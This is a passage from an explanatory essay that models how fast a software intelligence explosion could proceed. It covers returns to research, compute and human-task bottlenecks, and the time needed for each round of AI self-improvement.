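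Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, so L = CA. (Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates a takeoff with the same link between labour and software.) Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

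This has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. The usual measure is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles once. Growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The next doubling needs six papers, which takes two AIs three months, and the one after that needs 18, which takes four AIs four and a half months. But if each doubling takes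 only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

### What different values of r imply

With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AIs do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table gives the results for four values of r, with times in units of the first doubling time.

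| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 20.6 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.89 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take 21 months at r = 0.83 and about six months at r = 1.2. The difference is much smaller over the first three doublings, which would take 3.5 months at r = 0.83 and 2.7 months at r = 1.2.

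The starting speed can therefore matter more than whether r is above or below the threshold. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r = 0.9 in which the first doubling takes three days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still doubles about 30 times in the first year, a billionfold increase.

If r is below 1, the growth rate can't exceed its value at the moment AI takes over. That value depends on how much more research the AIs do than people did before. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. They warned that the first AIs able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand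 experts. If λ = 1, the starting speed is therefore uncertain by a factor of thousands.

Duplicated work would narrow that range. With λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast. Duplication also weakens any later acceleration. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so r determines whether growth accelerates and λ affects how sharply. At r = 1.89, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 means each doubling takes 85% as long as the last instead of 72%, and the time to infinity rises from 3.6 to 6.6 times the length of the first doubling.

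### Hall's and Solomonoff's models in terms of r

Neither Hall nor Solomonoff used Jones's equation, but we can rewrite both models in its terms. For Hall's model, A is the amount of AI labour that a dollar buys, which rises as hardware and software improve. The budget is fixed, so the workforce grows in proportion to A, and in Hall's model both grow at a constant rate. In Jones's equation, this happens only if λ = β, so Hall's steady growth corresponds to r = 1. If r is higher, growth rises above Hall's ceiling, and if r is lower, growth slows and falls below it.

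An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest one way growth could still stay close to exponential. People might restrict AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and relax the restrictions when it slowed, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID lockdowns. Hall's ceiling would then depend on policy, so the history of computing couldn't establish it.

In Solomonoff's second equation, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the research community, however advanced computers already are. This means λ = 1 and β = 0, so research has no diminishing returns and r is infinite.

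Solomonoff's equations still reach infinity in a finite time if we add diminishing returns, as long as β is below 1. Chip density doubled about five times while research effort doubled once, which suggests an r of about 5, or β = 0.2 if λ = 1. With that β and Solomonoff's budget of R = 0.1, the time to infinity rises from 11.0 years to 14.6.

### Estimating r from history

If a technology and the research effort behind it both grow exponentially, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's growth rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this to the American economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random variation in productivity gives about 0.25.

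They also studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated continually since before 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting about 100 Elo points as one doubling. Its strength jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so the researchers used statistical models that allow for jumps. They estimated an r of 0.83 for chess, slightly too low for acceleration.

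Returns to AI research itself look more favorable to an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers in each field to represent research effort. Their central estimates of returns are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The uncertainty is large, and the ranges for different fields overlap and include values both above and below 1.

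Eth and Davidson collect further estimates from work by the research group Epoch AI, along with one for graphics chips from an earlier report by Davidson:

| Technology | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Chess program | 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | Ho and Whitfill |
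| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Programs for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | Eth and Davidson |

The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a program needs to learn a task, not how much computation. The chip figure is probably somewhat too high, because it includes gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research.

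Eth and Davidson make a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt".

Their overall best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This range allows for two kinds of progress that most of the estimates miss: improvements made after a model's main training, which might raise r by a factor of up to two, and new abilities, which might plausibly double it again. They then reduce the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not have that. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that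 hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold. Doubling a measured r of 0.83 gives 1.66, and halving one of 1.89 gives 0.95.

### Choosing what to measure

To calculate r, researchers have to decide what counts as progress and what counts as effort. The number of papers in a field is a weak measure of effort, because many people who train models at AI companies publish little. It also misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some layers of a neural network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

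Estimates of r also depend on how widely researchers draw the boundaries of a field. A count of the people who worked on computer chess could include only the developers of the leading programs, or everyone in the world who studied game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort gives a lower r for the same progress.

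Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort a second way, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power about two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They estimated that software efficiency grew threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, half the estimate they got by counting papers.

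If we count only staff, the same figures give 1.29. The choice of software estimate matters even more. The table combines both measures of effort with four estimates of software progress. Two come from Gundlach and colleagues' work on 2012 to 2023, and the sixfold rate comes from the combined test scores of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Because the periods don't match, the table shows how sensitive r is to these choices but doesn't provide better estimates of it.

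| Software progress per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (gains that don't depend on scale) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2.1-fold (all gains, 2012–2023) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold (combined tests) | 2.11 | 1.56 |

An estimate of r based only on the number of researchers may also be too high, because computing power grew over the same period and may have caused much of the progress. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which labour and computing power contribute in proportion to their weights, and labour's weight is one third. If computing power stops growing, r falls to a third of its measured value, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson make a smaller reduction, partly because better software also reduces the computing power that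 experiments need.

Most of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation L = CA concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, while the studies of computer vision and language models track the compute needed for training. Eth and Davidson point out that developers usually train a smaller model on proportionally less data. If an improvement lets a model half the size perform equally well, that model takes half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train. If all progress were of this kind, r for running efficiency would be half of r for training efficiency, and the language model estimate would fall to 0.95.

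However, Eth and Davidson note that in image recognition, running efficiency and training efficiency improved at nearly the same rate. Developers can also use gains in training efficiency to make larger and more capable models, which may help research more than extra copies would. Tadepalli's model treats running efficiency and ability separately and replaces the single threshold with a two-part condition.

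### How much the data can tell us

Jones's equation has three unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least four observations of the technology, even if the measurements are perfect. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality rather than a detailed history, so they had to assume that progress was steady. If reasoning models sped up progress, these estimates are out of date.

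A long history doesn't necessarily help us estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of data on American productivity, but research effort and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 observations were worth only about three for this purpose. When both series grow steadily, we can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, but we learn almost nothing about either exponent. So even if we know that r is above 1, we can't tell from such data how sharply an explosion would accelerate.

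The same data provide only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random resamplings of the data, and in six of them more research appeared to slow progress. They don't believe it does, but they argue that anyone who uses r to predict the effect of more research needs some other reason to think that research caused the growth.

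The data came from Bloom and colleagues, who had tried to study more technologies but often couldn't find a suitable measure of research effort. Lighting was one example, because research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things had all lowered its price. The technologies with an estimate of r are therefore not a random sample.

Even a perfect estimate would be based on a period when the workforce grew gradually. Economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the inputs might grow a thousandfold within a few years. With enough researchers, the equation predicts unlimited progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative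 by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of the software limits the contribution that extra researchers can make. This alternative avoids the prediction of unlimited progress but is harder to fit to data.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same records. For example, researchers could randomly assign teams different amounts of computing power and count the improvements each team finds. This would separate the effect of computing power from that of labour, but testing whether the improvements work in the largest models would be very expensive.

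### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth rates in predictions of an intelligence explosion are implausible. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and reaches infinity after 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this need very strong evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is physically possible or a few considerations that point towards it.

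Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live near the surface and take any bait, while those that remain are deeper and warier. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law.

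These examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is smaller than λ. Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad's purposes because its r of about 5 is far above the threshold.

The American economy is a better example for Thorstad, since its r of 0.25 is well below the threshold of 1. Drug research may be another. Records of different technologies support different conclusions, and the estimates most relevant to AI software fall on both sides of the threshold.

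Thorstad also emphasises that acceleration has to last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The formula fit past data well, but growth later slowed, and the population was about eight billion when that date came. Similarly, an r above 1 today may not stay above 1 while AI improves a thousandfold. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason why those limits should be only slightly above human ability.

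Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, and the estimates of r don't meet it. But the estimates are also too uncertain to justify Hall's speed ceiling, since that would require evidence that r is no higher than 1 throughout a takeoff.

### Links between software, hardware and the economy

The condition r > 1 applies to one technology improving itself. But AI could also design better chips, and the money it earned could pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends Jones's approach to a network of research fields, where progress in each field can raise productivity in the others. In the paper's model, growth accelerates if the combined technological and economic feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

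A simplified example shows why the links matter. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, with a fixed budget. Each doubling of AI labour eventually leads to r doublings of software efficiency and of computing power per dollar, where r has its own value for each. Both gains increase AI labour, so the two values of r add up. Growth accelerates if their sum is above 1, even if neither is above 1 alone. In Hall's model, software and hardware grow at equal rates, so each would need an r of exactly 0.5.

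Even a small amount of automation in another field could be enough to make growth accelerate. If the r for software is 0.83, software can't sustain acceleration by itself. Suppose the r for chips is 5, but AI has only a 5% weight in chip research and people account for the rest. Chips then add 5% of 5, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.08. Growth would accelerate, though only slightly at first.

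Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The model reached infinity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The economic link removes Hall's fixed budget, because if AI raises output, companies can reinvest the proceeds in more chips. In the extreme case where machines do all the work of building machines, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build more. Growth is then exponential even without new ideas, and any technological progress speeds it up.

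This may be why Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the chip production loop the highest chance of being able to sustain accelerating progress by itself, at about 80%, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 50% for software. However, the loops with the best odds also depend on slow physical work. An intelligence explosion that relied on chip production could therefore accelerate for a long time and still be slower at first than a software-only burst that eventually stopped accelerating.

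## Limits set by scarce compute and by tasks only humans can do

AI labour can speed up progress only if the rest of the research process keeps up. Research requires computing power for experiments, and it also requires people until AI can do every research task. If either stays scarce, it can slow the whole process.

Amdahl's law, the rule about computers that Hall applied to the singularity, describes the simplest case. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and nobody can speed up 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and if AI does it a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 10. The whole project can never become ten times faster, and speeding up the AI's share tenfold already makes it more than five times faster.

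In the Foresight Institute essay, Hall considered parts that all improve, but at different rates. The total gain then has no ceiling, but growth eventually slows to the pace of the slowest part. Suppose the 90 days' work gets 49% faster every year, like recent AI chips, and the other 10 days' work gets 3% faster, like ordinary processors after 2015. After ten years, the whole project runs 11 times as fast. Over the next ten years, it speeds up by a factor of only 1.6.

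Both calculations assume that people keep organising the work the same way. If they find a way to cut the bottleneck from 10 days to one, the limit on the speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

### How far labour can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

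F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, L is labour, γ is the weight of computing power and F is the effective research effort. If K stays fixed while AI labour grows without limit, the effect on F depends on σ. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and F approaches a ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, F has no ceiling but grows more slowly than labour. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and F eventually grows in proportion to labour.

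Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to calculate maximum speeds for software progress, giving labour and computing power equal weight. The last column below follows that method, and the other columns apply the formula to finite amounts of labour. The numbers are multiples of today's pace and don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

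| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for labour and physical capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a maximum of about 6 times today's speed.

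A compute bottleneck that limits research to six times its current speed can stop an explosion from lasting, but it would still allow a fast start. If software efficiency now grows 3.2-fold a year, at six times that pace it would grow about a thousandfold a year. Diminishing returns would soon slow this growth. With β = 1 in Jones's equation and research at its maximum speed from the first day, efficiency would be 8 times its starting level after one year, 15 times after two and 22 times after three. AI labour on fixed hardware would grow by the same factors, so it would exceed Hall's ceiling for a little over two years and then fall below it.

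The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. At σ = 0.83, it is 243 times today's pace if computing power has a weight of one third, 32 times if the weight is one half, and about 8 times if it is two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation of r.

Forethought gives several reasons not to apply estimates from manufacturing to AI research. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might find such methods in days or weeks. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher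 at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages and GPU rental prices, then measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

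They did this in two ways. The first treats raw computing power as the input and gives σ = 2.58. At that value, labour can easily replace computing power, and whether progress accelerates depends on r.

The second version treats the input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. An improvement that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers may have to test it at nearly full size, and each test gets more expensive as the largest models grow. The estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing unless the company also ran more large experiments.

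The answers differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper over the period, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. When a company spends a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, it is probably using it to replace other inputs, whereas a larger share despite a rising price probably means the company can't do without it.

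Better algorithms would not remove the second kind of bottleneck. They let researchers test a model of fixed ability with less computation, but they also raise the ability of the largest models, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same. If σ is below 1, progress in this model accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

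The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments each company could run never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends entirely on changes in staff and prices. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

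Denain and Wu (2026) cast doubt on the ratio in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using evidence that became available when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Besides final training runs, developers use computing power to test ideas, generate training data and train models they never release. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the estimates of σ would not change, because they depend only on changes over time.

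The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above the threshold to below it. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would limit progress to about 300 times today's pace, which might be too high a limit to matter for a long time. The second estimate stayed close to or below zero in every check.

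### Whether small experiments are enough

If researchers can learn about large models from small ones, a shortage of frontier experiments matters less. A company that can rely on tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in test size doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to learn from models that are a smaller and smaller fraction of the largest model's size.

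Forethought argues that human researchers kept up the pace of algorithmic progress over ten years even though they could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. The number of possible experiments fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. However, if most of the measured progress came from growing training budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a shortage of large experiments could have slowed the discovery of new ideas without showing up in the efficiency figures.

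In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation went into the paper that introduced each one. Half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The team that invented the transformer did all its experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

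A quarter of the innovations required negligible computation. They were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check that the result was as good. Researchers still needed a lot of hardware to test some of them, but only briefly. An AI workforce could presumably make many such improvements without being limited by how many experiments it could run.

The computation behind the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs grew faster, so a typical experiment became smaller relative to the largest models, which supports Forethought's argument. But if an explosion packed ten years of progress into one, and experiments had to grow as much as they would have in ten ordinary years, they would need about 10,000 times as much computation by the end, which would be a problem on a fixed stock of chips. Part of the past growth, though, may reflect researchers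 using extra hardware because they had it.

Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, which could require enough computation to create a bottleneck. He also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed little computation may have contributed much more or much less than half of the progress.

Better experimental methods could make small tests more informative. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the performance of larger ones. The small models were very sensitive to their training settings, such as how quickly they learn. The researchers found no reliable pattern when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 256 combinations, the results followed a smooth curve that predicted the performance of models about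 ten times larger.

They then used this method to study where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its signals at a stable size, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Results from small models favored the placement that developers had eventually adopted. The whole study used about as much computation as a handful of training runs with a billion parameters. One run of that size uses as much computation as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters.

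This makes an explosion on fixed hardware more plausible, since AI researchers could do the careful tuning that people rarely have time for. But Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer, and their predictions became unreliable far beyond the sizes they had tested. One reasonable way of fitting the curves had the losing design eventually overtaking the winning one. The method also works only when the training data stay the same. Better data may account for most of the recent progress in training, so small experiments may be least reliable for predicting the kind of improvement that has helped most.

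According to Epoch AI, developers with little computing power, such as DeepSeek, have produced important new algorithms, but testing whether an algorithm works at scale often takes a lot of computation. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, which suggests that large experiments are valuable to companies whose researchers are human, scarce and expensive. But a company with millions of AI researchers would have good reason to put more labour into choosing each experiment, designing it well and stopping it early if it disappoints.

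Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, which would mean the bottleneck has little effect at first and a large effect later. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software progress multiplies effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year on fixed hardware. In a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and running AI models. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

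### The tasks left to people

Human labour can also be the scarce input. Tadepalli models AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which only people can do, with the numbers of people and chips fixed. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks per unit of computing power, so getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, not capability.

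Suppose that efficiency improves but capability doesn't. AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, and the human tasks come to determine the pace. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research can never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone, where σ now measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ = 0, the limit is tenfold, exactly as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, it is about 370-fold. Economists call this kind of drag from the slowest tasks the Baumol effect.

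If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it. The total amount of labour therefore stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again. An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as ratios, both of which have to be above 1:

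Efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

Capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

All the rates are logarithmic. The first ratio is a version of r that uses the cost of running AI instead of training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and the number of researchers at leading AI companies at 0.86, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

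The second ratio is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli's model instead assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and uses METR's time horizons to measure how fast that length is growing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Without the gains from larger training runs, the human-only share shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. Dividing this by 0.39 × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45.

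This margin is uncertain because only 15 of the tasks used for the estimate took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, while many research projects take months. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, capability returns would have been about 1.4. They would have been about 0.5 if, in addition, progress on one task couldn't make up at all for a lack of progress on another (σ = 0).

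To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the six inputs:

| | Central value | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't.

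The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other defensible choices would change it. For example, one sixth of the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to the very low figure for training gains that don't depend on scale. Dropping that figure would raise the central value for efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would instead lower it from 1.07 to 0.80. The simulation also assumes that the model is correct and relies on historical data.

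The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the draws, and they are centred close to 1. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24% of the uncertainty, and the remaining 31% or so depends on how the inputs combine.

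Even when both conditions hold, growth may accelerate only gently. In the long run, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by (r − 1)%, where r is the lower ratio. At the central value of 1.07, that is 0.07%, so a thousandfold increase in cumulative research would make growth only about 60% faster.

The capability condition also helps explain why forecasts for the wider economy differ so much. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that automating 13% of tasks could be enough for explosive growth, but only by assuming that σ = 1, which rules out bottlenecks from human tasks. With such bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

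Tadepalli's model leaves out some routes to an explosion. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, although their share can become tiny, so it doesn't apply to fully automated research. An AI far better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

The most important omission works in the other direction, because the model uses all its computing power to run AI researchers and none to train new models or test ideas. If a developer set aside a fixed share of its chips for experiments, the only effect would be a smaller AI workforce at the start. But if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and labour can't replace large experiments, research on a fixed stock of chips would stop speeding up even if both of Tadepalli's ratios were well above 1.

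## How long each round of improvement takes

A better algorithm speeds up AI research only after developers have designed it, trained a model that uses it, tested that model and put it to work on research. Jones's equation leaves out this delay. With L = CA, a gain in efficiency instantly enlarges the AI workforce, which immediately starts looking for the next gain.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel back. Those steps are so short that an equation with instant feedback describes the noise well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

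### Training runs and chip cycles

In March 2025, training a leading AI model took about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier releases, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A round that depends on new chips takes years. Ord's examples range from an AI rewriting its own scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), which can take seconds, to designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips), which would take decades.

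Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But it also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on current trends.

The length of a useful training run is limited because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose these improvements together multiply effective compute by e^g each year, and the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length L years has to start L years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to Le^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes g 1.40 and the best length 8.6 months.

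By the same formula, training runs should be shorter during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale and hardware kept its old pace, the best length would be about one month. The recent lengthening of training runs is therefore weak evidence that they would stay long during an intelligence explosion.

Other steps may be harder to shorten. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that validating new systems may take more resources, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation quicker to develop. Producing training data could also take more work. Developers now use text and demonstrations from people, but an AI that has surpassed people would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes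 that this would slow the process but not stop it.

### When rounds can add up to infinity

In Ord's model, A_n is the AI's capability after n rounds and T_n is the generation time of the nth round. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If A_n never exceeds some level, no number of rounds can take capability past that level. If the sum is finite and A_n is unbounded, infinitely many rounds fit before a finite date, and by then capability has exceeded every level.

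If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, capability never reaches infinity in a finite time, however much each round gains. Suppose the first round takes a year and the nth takes 1/n of a year. These times add up without limit, like the doubling times in Moravec's doubly exponential case, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability reaches infinity even if every round adds the same fixed amount. Even the slower schedule fits 82 rounds into the first five years.

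Ord expects generation times to have a minimum. If they do, Solomonoff's and Moravec's models no longer produce infinities, and neither does Jones's equation when r is above 1.

Growth can outpace every exponential even if all rounds take equally long. If each round adds the square of the current capability, so that A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n², capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five rounds. From the second round on, the number of digits roughly doubles each time. With instant feedback, the corresponding equation is dA/dt = A², and capability becomes infinite within the length of a single round. With three-month rounds, the discrete version takes 15 months to reach 3.3 million and never becomes infinite.

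### How much a minimum round length limits growth

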